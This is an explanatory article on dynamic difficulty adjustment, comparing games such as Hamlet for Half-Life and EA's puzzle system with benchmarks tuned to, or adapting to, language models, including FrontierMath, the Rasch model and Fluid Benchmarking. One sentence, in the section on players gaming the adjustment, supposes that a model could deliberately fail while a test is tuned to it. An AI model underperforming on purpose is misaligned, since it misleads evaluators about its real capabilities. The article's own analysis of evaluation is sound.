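# Dynamic difficulty adjustment in games and benchmarks tuned to the models they test

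## How a test's difficulty can follow the one being tested

Dynamic difficulty adjustment changes a game's challenge during play according to how the player is performing. Some people who build benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, now do something similar. They choose, generate, filter or rewrite test items (single questions or tasks) according to what a current model gets right. This model is called the target model. The usual measure of its performance is its pass rate, which is the share of items, or of repeated attempts at one item, that it gets right.

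A test built around one model's answers may measure how capable models are in general, or it may be a collection of things that this one model happens to be bad at. Telling the two apart takes a little mathematics. Builders take this risk because tests that stay the same become less useful over time.

### Why fixed tests wear out

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same items, which makes scores easy to compare. But the items don't change as models improve, so eventually the leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers call this saturation.

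FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI, went through this quickly. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet known in English as QbitAI, leading models solved under 2% of the problems when Epoch AI released the first three tiers in November 2024. Epoch AI later added a fourth tier, for which professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks on single problems. When Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025 the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Five days later Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave the best score as 6.3% and noted that most leading models scored zero. (Tier 4 had 48 scored problems, so the two figures differ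 by less than one problem.)

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 97.6% for the new model. GPT-6 Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated fourteen months after the tier's launch.

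The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Some of the rise in scores may come from this revision, since a model can match a wrong answer key only by luck. But the other 31 problems did not change, and models went from solving at most a few of them to solving nearly all.

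In September 2026, Tier 4 could still separate weaker models, with Claude Opus 5 at 73.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% in OpenAI's table, but it had no room left above the best model. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were even closer together, with all six models in the same table between 92.6% and 96.0%. Such close scores can hide real differences. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) cite a Claude Opus model and a Qwen Plus model that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA but were more than 20 points apart on a harder test, SuperGPQA.

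These cases are not unusual. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of the top five scores on each of 60 language-model benchmarks with the noise expected from a test of that size. They rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so the evidence is thin. Larger tests were less saturated because they can detect smaller differences between models. Among other remedies, the researchers recommend updating tests as models improve. They also note that saturation is sometimes good news, because if the test was valid, the models may have mastered the task.

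The obvious response is to write a harder test, but it is easy to make it too hard. One of Tier 4's successors asks models to settle 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave it to five models; GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. The zeros don't show which of those four models is better, just as four scores of 100% wouldn't. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, call the crowding of scores at the bottom a floor effect and crowding at the top a ceiling effect. A test builder who wants to avoid both has a reason to adjust the test's difficulty to the models being tested.

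### The feedback loop

The basic procedure is the same whether a person or a program carries it out:

1. Give the target model some items and measure its pass rate.
2. Compare the pass rate with a goal, such as 50%.
3. Make the items harder if the model did better than the goal, and easier if it did worse.
4. Test the model again, and continue until the gap is small or the budget runs out.

In *Automating Benchmark Design*, Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) express the loop as an algorithm. A language model, the designer, proposes settings for a program that generates problems. The program makes a small batch with known answers, and the target model attempts them. The algorithm then computes the gap |ρ̂ − ρ|, where ρ is the pass rate the builder requested and ρ̂ is the rate the target model achieved. The designer receives a summary of earlier rounds before proposing new settings.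 After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the settings that came closest to the requested pass rate. The researchers tested requested rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

Epoch AI did something similar by hand. According to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the problems in the first three tiers by April 2025, and the project moved on to a fourth. At a two-day meeting in Berkeley, mathematicians tried draft problems on advanced AI models, reworked them so the models could not solve them too easily, and threw many out, according to Research in Poland (2025). Tier 4's initial difficulty therefore depended partly on how particular models had answered, even though the test was fixed once published.

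Tests differ in how often they adjust to the model. One that chooses each question based on the previous answer may adjust dozens of times in a single session, whereas a builder who tries a batch of questions on a model once and drops the easy ones adjusts the test only once. The target pass rate also varies. Many builders aim for 50%, because items a model passes about half the time reveal the most about its ability. Others want the model to fail nearly everything, so that the test stays useful for longer.

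### Ability, difficulty and model-specific weakness

To say what a tuned score means, one needs a way of describing models and items together. The simplest in common use is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960 and which Wang and colleagues apply to language models:

p = σ(θ − β)

Here p is the probability that a model passes an item, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and β (beta) is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and p depends only on the gap between them, θ − β. The function σ (sigma) turns this gap into a probability: σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%.

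The ceiling effect follows from the formula. Two models with abilities 5 and 6 score 98.2% and 99.3% on items of difficulty 1, and a test would need a great many items to detect that difference of about one point. On items of difficulty 5.5, they score 38% and 62%.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Builders set the zero and place the items by calibration, which means collecting answers from reference models and estimating the difficulties that best fit their passes and failures. Wang and colleagues used nine reference models and set their average ability to zero.

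The Rasch model gives each language model a single ability, but real models are better at some kinds of task than others. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale (its units are not those of the Rasch model). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A typical software task is therefore harder for Astra than its overall score would predict.

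A third term can stand for this unevenness at the level of single items:

p = σ(θ − β − ε)

Each pair of model and item has its own ε (epsilon). A positive ε means the item is harder for that model than the model's ability and the item's difficulty predict, which is a model-specific weakness. A negative ε is a model-specific strength. In the plain Rasch model, ε is always zero.

Language models answer with some randomness, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence of a weakness. Wang and colleagues tested each model on each item 40 times, which reduces the standard error of a pass rate near 50% to about 8 percentage points. The repeats let them separate chance from what they call model–item misfit, the closest quantity in their work to ε.

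But testing one model repeatedly cannot separate an item's general difficulty, β, from that model's particular weakness on it, ε. Suppose a target model of ability 1 passes an item 27% of the time. The item may be hard for every model (β = 2, ε = 0), or it may be fairly easy but expose a weakness in this one (β = 0, ε = 2). Ability minus β and ε is −1 in both cases, so the target's pass rate is the same. A second model of the same ability, without the weakness, would pass 27% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

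Every benchmark tuned to a model has this problem. Tuning can lower the target model's pass rate by raising β, which makes the test harder for other models too, and the test can still rank them by capability. Tuning can also lower the pass rate by finding items with a large ε. The test then mostly measures the target model's weak spots, and a rival of equal ability may do well on it. Testing other models is the only way to find out whether the items transfer, meaning they are also hard for those models and rank them sensibly.

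### Equal scores from unequal models

Tuning makes scores hard to interpret even when every ε is zero. Suppose model A has ability 1 and model B has ability 2, and a builder tunes a separate test for each model until that model passes half the items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (θ) | 1 | 2 |
| Difficulty of its tuned test (β) | 1 | 2 |
| Score on its tuned test | 50% | 50% |
| Score on a shared test of difficulty 1 | 50% | 73% |

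Both tuned scores are 50% because the builder chose that target in advance, and they would be equal whatever the models' abilities. The difference between A and B appears in the difficulty settings instead. Someone who sees only the scores would conclude that the models are equally good, although B scores 23 points higher on a shared test.

The two models can still be compared if the builder reports the difficulty settings and they mean the same thing for both. A model that passes half the items on a test of difficulty 2 has ability 2, which can be compared with an ability of 1. Comparison is harder when the settings are not in units of difficulty. If A's test used puzzles on a six-by-six grid and B's used a nine-by-nine grid, B is probably stronger, but the grid sizes alone do not show by how much. If the builder rewrote A's questions in one way and B's in another, it may be impossible to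 tell even which model is stronger. A tuned score is therefore meaningful only alongside a difficulty on a scale shared by all the models. That scale has to be based on several models' answers, because the answers of one model do not separate β from ε.

### What a builder can adjust

How much of this trouble a benchmark runs into depends largely on which part of the test its builder changes.

The mildest way to adapt a test to a model is to change which items the model sees. The builder starts with a pool of items whose difficulty has already been measured from other models' answers, and picks those that suit the model being tested. Because the difficulty labels are set beforehand, the model's weaknesses can lower its score without changing the labels.

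A builder who generates tasks with a program can instead change the program's settings. Dsouza and colleagues used puzzles about particles on a board, whose difficulty depends on the size of the board and the number and kinds of moves. The program generates new problems under each setting, so the adjustment loop cannot select individual problems that the target model fails. It can still settle on a kind of problem that the model is unusually bad at, such as one with many rotations.

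In filtering, the builder tries existing items on one or more models and decides which to keep. The resulting test depends heavily on the rule for keeping them. Wang and colleagues keep an item if at least one of their nine reference models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, which removes items that each model either nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A builder who keeps only the items that one model got wrong will collect hard items, but also items the model missed because of its particular weaknesses or unlucky guesses.

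Finally, the builder can change the wording of the items. Wang and colleagues take a plain request and add complications such as a length limit, a role-play frame or a persuasive objection to a correct answer. There are far more phrasings than questions to search through, and some may confuse one model for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Rewording can also change what the item measures. A factual question with five formatting rules also tests how well a model follows instructions, so a model that knows the fact may still fail.

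## Hamlet and difficulty adjustment in games

Video games used this kind of feedback loop long before anyone tuned a benchmark to a language model. *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (2004) described Hamlet, a system that Hunicke and Chapman built into the engine of Valve's first-person shooter Half-Life. In a shooter, the player explores, fights enemies and picks up supplies such as ammunition and health packs. Most single-player games let people choose a setting such as easy or hard, but the overall challenge stayed much the same after that, however well they played. Hamlet was meant to adjust the challenge during play.

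Hunicke and Chapman treated the player's supplies like a shop's stock, using mathematics from inventory theory, which deals with how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain. Health is one of these supplies. Health packs add to it, enemies reduce it, and a player who runs out dies.

### How Hamlet estimated danger

Hamlet was meant to help players who were flailing, not every player who got hurt. Hunicke and Chapman used "flailing" to describe a player repeatedly drifting towards a point where their supplies cannot meet the game's immediate demands. Their example is a player who keeps dying in the same fight, often with most of the enemies still alive.

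To see trouble coming, Hamlet recorded the damage the player took at each tick of the game's clock. Call the average damage per tick m and its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies, s. Over the next t ticks, the total damage has an average of mt and a standard deviation of s√t. A sum of many independent random amounts roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the chance that the damage will exceed the player's current health, z, is

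P(shortfall) = 1 − Φ((z − mt) / (s√t))

Here Φ (phi) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Standard programming libraries include a function for it, so a game can update the estimate during play.

The formula assumes that the chance of a hit stays constant and that one hit does not make another more likely. Real fights probably break both assumptions, since an enemy with a clear shot tends to hit more than once. Damage then comes in bursts, and the total varies more than the formula predicts. Hunicke and Chapman offered the estimate only as a crude indicator, noting that it works best for the near future and less well when the game has recorded little damage.

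### One fight, with numbers

In the paper's worked example, a player enters the second fight of the game Case Closed with 45% health, against four enemies. Hunicke and Chapman give no damage figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose full health is 100 points and the enemies together deal an average of 4 points of damage per second, with a standard deviation of 5. Over ten seconds, the expected damage is 40 points, with a standard deviation of 5 × √10, or about 16. The player has 45 points, so the chance of running out of health within ten seconds is about 38%.

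With the same figures, the chance is about 1% over a five-second window and 94% over a twenty-second window, so a designer has to choose how far ahead to look as well as how much risk to accept.

If the player keeps dying in this fight, Hamlet can leave a health pack in the scene, strengthen the player's ammunition, or make the enemies' attacks weaker or less accurate. The table shows how two of these changes would affect the ten-second risk, with the standard deviation kept the same for simplicity.

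| Change | Health | Average damage per second | Chance of running out in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 4 | 38% |
| Health pack worth 15 points | 60 | 4 | 10% |
| Less accurate enemies | 45 | 3 | 17% |
| Both | 60 | 3 | 3% |

Making both changes at once removes nearly all the danger and much of the point of the fight. Hunicke and Chapman wanted Hamlet to make changes step by step, leaving room for trial and error, and to decide whether to intervene again based on how the earlier changes had worked.

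If a player needed a lot of help over time, Hamlet could also lower the health of enemies that had not yet appeared, put more supplies on the bodies of defeated enemies, or replace upcoming enemies with a type the player had beaten more often.

These later changes are easier to hide. If an enemy in plain view suddenly starts missing, the player may notice, but they can't know how strong an unseen enemy was going to be. Later changes are also harder to judge, because the player's situation may be different by the time they take effect. Hunicke and Chapman worried that one poor adjustment could require further corrections, until the game became erratic. To restrain the system, they planned to give each intervention a cost based on factors such as how often the player had died or repeated the fight and how many times Hamlet had already helped.

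The designer would also choose Hamlet's target. Under a policy called Comfort Zone, the player would stay at about 50% health, with occasional dips towards 25% and peaks towards 75%. Discomfort Zone, for experienced players, would make supplies scarce and enemies more accurate, so the player would spend most of the time fighting back from 15 or 20% health.

The part of Hamlet that adjusts difficulty was still in development in 2004, and Hunicke and Chapman had not yet evaluated it. They planned to fit players with heart-rate monitors and to consider the system a success if players stayed equally aroused over time and survived longer.

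Hunicke's 2005 player study compared difficulty adjustment with no adjustment. According to Hergenrather (2020), in *Dynamic Difficulty*, players performed better with an adjustment algorithm, and it did not impede their sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions decide what happens. Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020), in their survey *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, credit Hunicke with observing that adjustment can improve the player's experience without sophisticated AI. Better performance is weak evidence of a better experience, since a game that gives players health packs should keep them alive longer whether or not they enjoy it. The result on agency is more interesting, because hidden help could easily have made players feel cheated.

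### Flow, and what companies measure instead

Hunicke and Chapman took their idea of a good experience from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who used the word "flow" for the absorbed state people reach in an activity that is neither boring nor frustrating. On a chart of challenge against skill, flow is a diagonal band. Too much challenge for one's skill leads to anxiety, and too little leads to boredom. Players improve with practice, so the challenge has to rise to keep them in flow.

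The theory does not settle how hard a game should be. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend a game that is equally hard and easy, and suggest accepting difficulties between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chess players seem to prefer harder games. PC Gamer's *Losing it* describes a 2011 study of internet chess by Csikszentmihalyi and Sami Abuhamdeh, in which people had the most fun against opponents they beat only 25% of the time. In the Rasch model, such an opponent is about 1.1 units stronger than the player. Guo, Thawonmas and Ren, whose 2024 abstract appears in University XP's *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, think the field relies on flow theory to an unhealthy degree.

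Enjoyment is also hard to measure while someone is playing. Whether they keep playing is much easier to record, and companies have a commercial reason to care about it. In an experiment described by Columbia Business School, people who got an easier game bought fewer extras to help them through a given round. But on average they played ten more rounds and came back on one more day, and overall revenue rose.

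### Adjusting a puzzle game to keep people playing

In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Xue, Wu and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts explicitly aimed to keep people playing. They tested their system in one of the company's mobile games, a match-three puzzle in which players swap neighbouring pieces to line up three of the same colour. The game has more than 200 levels, and players must win each one to unlock the next.

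Their model keeps track of the player's level, k, and the number of the current attempt at it, t. After each round the player wins and moves up, loses and tries again, or quits for good. (In practice, the researchers counted seven days without play as quitting.) Let w be the chance of winning, a the chance of quitting after a win, and b the chance of quitting after a loss. The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is then

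R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − a)R(k + 1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − b)R(k, t + 1)

The 1 counts the current round, and the other two terms count the rounds that follow a win and a loss. A computer can work backwards from the last level to find, for each level and attempt, the win rate that gives the most rounds in total.

If the quitting rates do not depend on w, as Xue and colleagues assume, the formula is linear in w, so the best choice is the easiest or the hardest setting the level allows. Suppose a player who stays can expect 100 more rounds after a win and 102 after a loss, because they still have to beat this level after losing. If 2% of players quit after a win and 5% after a loss, a win leads to an average of 98 more rounds and a loss to about 97, so the system should make the level easy. If only 3% quit after a loss, a loss leads to about 99 more rounds, and the system should make the level hard.

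The system helps frustrated players only when help will keep them playing. Xue and colleagues counted rounds partly to rule out a solution that made everything easy and rushed players to the end.

The researchers changed the difficulty by choosing among 100 starting boards for each level. They knew from records of earlier play how often people won from each board. On one level, the win rate ran from 15% on the hardest board to 75% on the easiest, so a player who always got the hardest would need about five times as many attempts as one who always got the easiest. The researchers could have changed the level's goal instead, but people would have noticed this when they retried, and winning would have meant less to them. The system chose at random among the five most suitable boards to avoid repeating a board.

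Electronic Arts tested the system against the game's normal method of picking boards at random. The share of players with adjusted boards increased over three phases.

| Phase | Share of players with adjusted boards | Length | Gain in rounds played (iOS, Android) | Gain in playing time (iOS, Android) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | About one month | 4.4%, 4.5% | 4.4%, 4.8% |
| 2 | 40% | About one month | 7.0%, 7.9% | 7.9%, 9.0% |
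| 3 | 70% | About four months, still running at publication | 7.2%, 6.3% | 8.0%, 7.3% |

The gains in rounds were statistically significant in every phase. Xue and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in the first phase to a lack of data, since they built that version with data from a limited early release and the first two weeks after the worldwide launch. Revenue from purchases did not differ significantly between the groups. They thought this was probably because the players the system kept were unlikely to spend money anyway.

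This is good evidence that the system made people play more, though it does not show that they had more fun. The system set difficulty by level and number of attempts, so two people on their fourth attempt at level 50 got the same difficulty, even if one had nearly won the last three rounds and the other had never come close.

### Setting targets so that a fixed share of players finish

In *DL-DDA*, Ben Or, Kolomenkin and Shabat (2021) of the game company Playtika set each player a points target in an eight-day mini-game inside a larger online game. A neural network computed the target from 40 measures of that player's behaviour over the previous two weeks.

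The researchers sorted players into 200 groups with similar behaviour and trained the network to balance two aims within each group. Each target should be close to the score the player actually reached, and similar players should get similar targets. The quantity to minimise was

variance of the targets + average of (actual score − target)²

The two parts have equal weight, so the best target is halfway between the player's own score and the group's average. If three players would score 80, 100 and 120, their best targets are 90, 100 and 110.

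With those targets, two of the three players would finish. Playtika's product team wanted only 8–10% of players to finish. This constraint is hard for a neural network to learn because the network learns by making small changes that reduce its error. Most small changes to the targets leave the same players finishing, so the completion rate doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower them.

Ben Or and colleagues worked around this by alternating between training the network on the two aims and adjusting the targets. They raised the targets if too many players would finish and lowered them if too few would, and continued until the process settled. In the example, raising every target by 5 points would mean only the best player could finish.

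In a live test, about 200,000 players got targets from the network, and about 800,000 others got targets from a set of if-then rules that the company had refined over several years. With the network's targets, 8.7% of players finished, which was within the desired range, compared with 12.0% under the rules. The difference was clearer when the results were broken down by group. Under the rules, 49 of the 200 groups had more than 16% of their players finish, compared with only 5 groups with the network.

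The network was clearly better at producing the completion rate the company had asked for, but the test did not address whether people enjoyed the mini-game more. More than nine in ten players missed their target, which suggests that challenge and skill were not evenly balanced. The targets also stayed the same for all eight days, so players whose target was too high never got a lower one.

### When players notice

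The best-known complaint about difficulty adjustment comes from racing games. Compton (2019), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, explains rubber-banding, in which the computer's cars speed up when the player is ahead and slow down when the player is behind. The effect grows with the gap, as if an elastic band joined the cars. This keeps races close, but players can often see it happening, and they find it unfair that the computer's cars follow different rules. Rubber-banding also takes away some of the reward for driving well. Compton thinks designers often apply it too aggressively, and notes that leaving the other cars far behind can be as satisfying as a close finish.

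The Mario Kart series adds a similar effect through the items it gives out during a race. Players near the front get weak items, and players at the back get powerful ones that can carry them past much of the field. A player who moves from last place to first immediately starts getting weak items.

Other games make smaller changes and hide them better. Compton gives the example of Silent Hill: Shattered Memories, in which enemies chase the player through nightmare scenes. Each time the player dies, the enemies lose a sense, such as smell or hearing, which makes it harder for them to find the player. After enough deaths, there are also fewer enemies. Sepulveda and colleagues recommend making changes when the player is dead or the scene is changing, and limiting how much and how often any setting can change.

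Players who notice the adjustment can exploit it. According to an article on the trade website Game Developer, people learn to pretend to be worse than they are. Wikipedia's article *Dynamic game difficulty balancing* includes an example from the designers Andrew Rollings and Ernest Adams, in which players deliberately played badly before hard levels to make those levels easier. Playtika's system may be open to the same trick, since two weeks of poor play should lead to a lower points target. A language model that failed on purpose while someone tuned a test to it would also get an easier test, and its final score would still match the builder's target.

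Some players resent the help. According to Game Developer, people who discover it can feel patronised, especially if they cannot turn it off. A researcher who studies cheating told PC Gamer that most players go to great lengths not to cheat, because they want to earn their achievements. Secret help makes it harder for them to know whether they have earned them. Adams (2008) argued in *The Designer's Notebook* that it is often better to let players set the difficulty themselves.

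### What carries over to testing

A benchmark builder who tunes a test to a model uses the same loop, with the model's pass rate in place of a player's health or win rate. The choice of what to control matters in both settings, because a pass rate, like the measures used in games, can change for more than one reason. Hamlet tracked health, but a cautious player who hides behind crates may stay healthy without fighting well. In the match-three game, the number of rounds can go up because people enjoy a level or because they keep losing it.

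Overreaction is also a danger in both settings. If a test is 1 unit too hard for a model on the Rasch scale and the builder corrects half of the remaining gap each time, the gap shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25. If the builder instead changes the difficulty by 1.8 times the gap, the test becomes 0.8 units too easy, then 0.64 too hard, then 0.51 too easy. With any multiple above 2, each error is larger than the one before.

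The builder also has to estimate the gap from a limited number of answers. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of ten items, its measured pass rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A builder who corrected for the full measured gap after every batch of ten would keep changing a test that was already about right. Larger batches and smaller steps both reduce this problem.

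Unlike a benchmark, a game is free to treat each player differently, because it does not need to compare players. When Hamlet swaps the coming enemies for a type the player is good at beating, it uses a strength particular to that player, the negative ε of the previous section. This may well make the game better for that player. But if a test builder replaced a model's geometry problems with algebra because the model was better at algebra, the model's score would rise and nobody would have learned anything about its general ability.

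Playtika's system similarly makes players harder to compare. It evened out completion rates across groups of players, and the more it did so, the less one could infer about players' skill from whether they finished. This did not matter to the company, which wanted a certain share of players to finish and was not trying to rank them. A game can also keep its adjustments secret, but a score on a tuned benchmark means little unless the difficulty settings are reported with it.

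The match-three game comes closest to what a test needs. Its boards' difficulty ratings came from the results of many players, so one person's particular weaknesses barely affected them. Adaptive tests for language models choose questions in much the same way.

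## Fluid Benchmarking: choosing questions from a pool already graded for difficulty

Tests that adjust to the person taking them are much older than language models. The simplest is the staircase, from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In a staircase hearing test, a tone gets quieter each time the person hears it and louder each time they miss it. The volume soon moves up and down around one level, which is recorded as the result.

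With equal steps up and down, the tone settles where the person hears it half the time. If the tester lowers the volume only after two hits in a row, the tone settles at a slightly louder level, where the chance of two hits in a row is 50% and the chance of a hit on any one try is √0.5, or about 71%. Both rules fix the success rate in advance, so people with good and bad hearing differ only in the volume they end up at.

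A tester can lower a tone's volume by an exact amount but can't adjust a question's difficulty that way, so someone has to find out how hard each question is before the test begins. *Computer-Adaptive Testing* (Linacre, 2000) describes how Alfred Binet did this for his intelligence tests in 1905. Binet ranked the questions by difficulty, started with a group near his guess at the child's level, and moved to harder or easier groups until the child often failed or often succeeded.

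Computerized adaptive testing does the same thing one question at a time. In Linacre's example, a child with an ability of 50 on a 100-point scale passes items of difficulty 30 and 40, fails one at 50, passes at 45, 48 and 52, fails at 54 and 51, and passes at 49. The estimate of the child's level becomes steadily more precise and settles close to 50.

The NCLEX, a licensing exam for nurses, works this way. According to NCSBN (2012), the council of nursing boards that runs the exam, each pool has about 1,700 to 2,000 items, and hundreds of candidates have already tried each item. The computer chooses items that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the test usually stops when it is 95% certain that the candidate is above or below the passing standard.

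### From nurses to language models

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models. It focuses mainly on pretraining, the long first stage of training, when developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether it is still improving. An early checkpoint does little better than random guessing, so questions that suit it are useless for testing the finished model.

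Fluid Benchmarking adds one number to the Rasch model:

p = σ(a(θ − β))

The new term, a, is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If a is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the rates are 62% and 38%, so the item distinguishes the two models much less clearly. Low discrimination can be a sign of a faulty item. For example, if the answer key is wrong, better models may do no better on it.

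Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and β for each item from the recorded answers of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for openly available models. The leaderboard covers six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They left out the six models they planned to test and those models' relatives. They also left out fine-tuned and merged models, because clusters of near-copies could distort the estimates.

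The researchers gave each benchmark its own scale after trying a single scale for all six and finding that it hid a weakness in one model. Amber-6.7B becomes less truthful during pretraining, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA falls. But its estimated ability on the combined scale rose, because the fit gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend.

### Choosing the next item

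The computer chooses items by their Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer is expected to narrow down the test-taker's ability. For this model it is

I = a² × p × (1 − p)

An item is most informative when p is 50%, where I equals a²/4. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit of information and an item with a discrimination of 0.5 provides 0.0625, so it takes sixteen of the less discriminating items to replace one of the others. Information adds up over the test, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

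The test then runs as follows:

1. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current ability estimate.
2. Give the model the item with the most.
3. Re-estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far, leaving a and β alone.
4. Repeat until the model has answered the planned number of items.

For step 3, Hofmann and colleagues find the most probable ability given the answers and a starting assumption about how abilities are spread. If the assumption is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is the θ that satisfies

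θ = sum of a × (u − p) over the items answered

where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A surprising success raises the estimate a lot, an expected one raises it a little, and items with high discrimination count for more.

The table below shows three rounds with an invented pool of five items. The last three columns give each item's information when the computer chooses.

| Item | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (β) | Round 1 (estimate 0) | Round 2 (estimate 0.52) | Round 3 (estimate 0.31) |
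|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | used | used |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.80 | used |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| E | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

In round 1 the computer picks item A. The model gets it right, and its estimated ability rises from 0 to 0.52. The computer then picks B, which provides the most information because it discriminates better, even though C and D are closer in difficulty to the new estimate. The model gets B wrong, which lowers the estimate to 0.31. In round 3 the computer picks C, the model gets it right, and the estimate rises to 0.58.

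The standard error is still about 0.69, larger than the estimate. Reducing it to 0.3 would take about 11 units of information in total, or at least a dozen items as good as A.

### How well it worked

Hofmann and colleagues tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints of each of the six models on all six benchmarks. They compared Fluid Benchmarking with several ways of choosing one fixed set of items for every model. Anchor Points picks representatives from clusters of similar items. Like Fluid Benchmarking, tinyBenchmarks and metabench use statistical models of items and abilities. SMART and MAGI are harder versions of ARC Challenge and MMLU.

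They used three measures. For validity, they checked how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. For variance, they measured how much scores jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. For saturation, they measured how consistently scores rose during training, since scores on a saturated test stop rising even when the model improves. The fourth aim, efficiency, was to do well on these measures with few items. Each cell below gives the rival method's result first and Fluid Benchmarking's second, with the same number of items.

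| Rival | Items per benchmark | Rank distance (lower is better) | Variation between checkpoints (lower is better) | Correlation with training progress (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 10 | 20.0, 10.1 | 28.3, 10.7 | 0.48, 0.76 |
| Anchor Points | 50 | 15.2, 8.8 | 19.1, 6.5 | 0.62, 0.86 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8, 8.7 | 30.5, 6.1 | 0.69, 0.85 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7, 8.6 | 17.9, 5.5 | 0.79, 0.85 |
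| SMART | 460 | 15.9, 14.0 | 10.0, 2.8 | 0.88, 0.97 |
| MAGI | 1,848 | 14.5, 8.3 | 20.4, 4.8 | 0.64, 0.77 |

Fluid Benchmarking performed best in every comparison, but its lead in validity over metabench was tiny. A test of the same scoring method on randomly chosen items showed why. With 100 items per benchmark, plain accuracy on random items gave a rank distance of 16.9. Scoring those items by estimated ability reduced it to 10.6, and choosing items adaptively reduced it to 8.7. Most of the gain in validity therefore came from knowing how hard the items were. Adaptive choice produced most of the reduction in variation, which fell from 19.8 to 17.8 with the new scoring and then to 6.1 when items were also chosen adaptively.

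Fifty adaptively chosen items also did better than full-benchmark accuracy on all three measures. The difference was small for validity (8.8 against 9.1) and saturation (0.86 against 0.85) but large for variation (6.5 against 23.8). The variation measure probably exaggerates the gap. It divides the jumps between checkpoints by the overall change from first to last, so a model whose score ends near where it began gets a huge value even if the score hardly moves during training.

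The method selected fewer mislabelled questions. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. The method also helped on the nearly saturated HellaSwag test. Over the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on 500 random items fluctuated around the same level, while the ability estimate from 500 adaptive items kept rising.

### ATLAS, a larger version

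Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built a similar system called ATLAS for finished models. They calibrated it on more than 3,000 models and added a third number for each item, the chance that a weak model gets it right, for example by guessing. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items, so it uses more of the pool, and it stops when the standard error is small enough. Every model answers between 30 and 500 items.

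On HellaSwag, which has 5,600 items, ATLAS used an average of 41 items to estimate ability with an error of 0.157 relative to its estimate from the whole benchmark. The error with 100 random items was 0.240. On WinoGrande the advantage was much smaller, with an error of 0.155 from 70 adaptive items and 0.167 from 100 random ones.

ATLAS gave ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 to two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, because one had answered more of the harder questions correctly. The Rasch model would have rated them equal, since its ratings depend only on the number of correct answers when everyone takes the same test. ATLAS gives more credit for items that separate strong models from weak ones.

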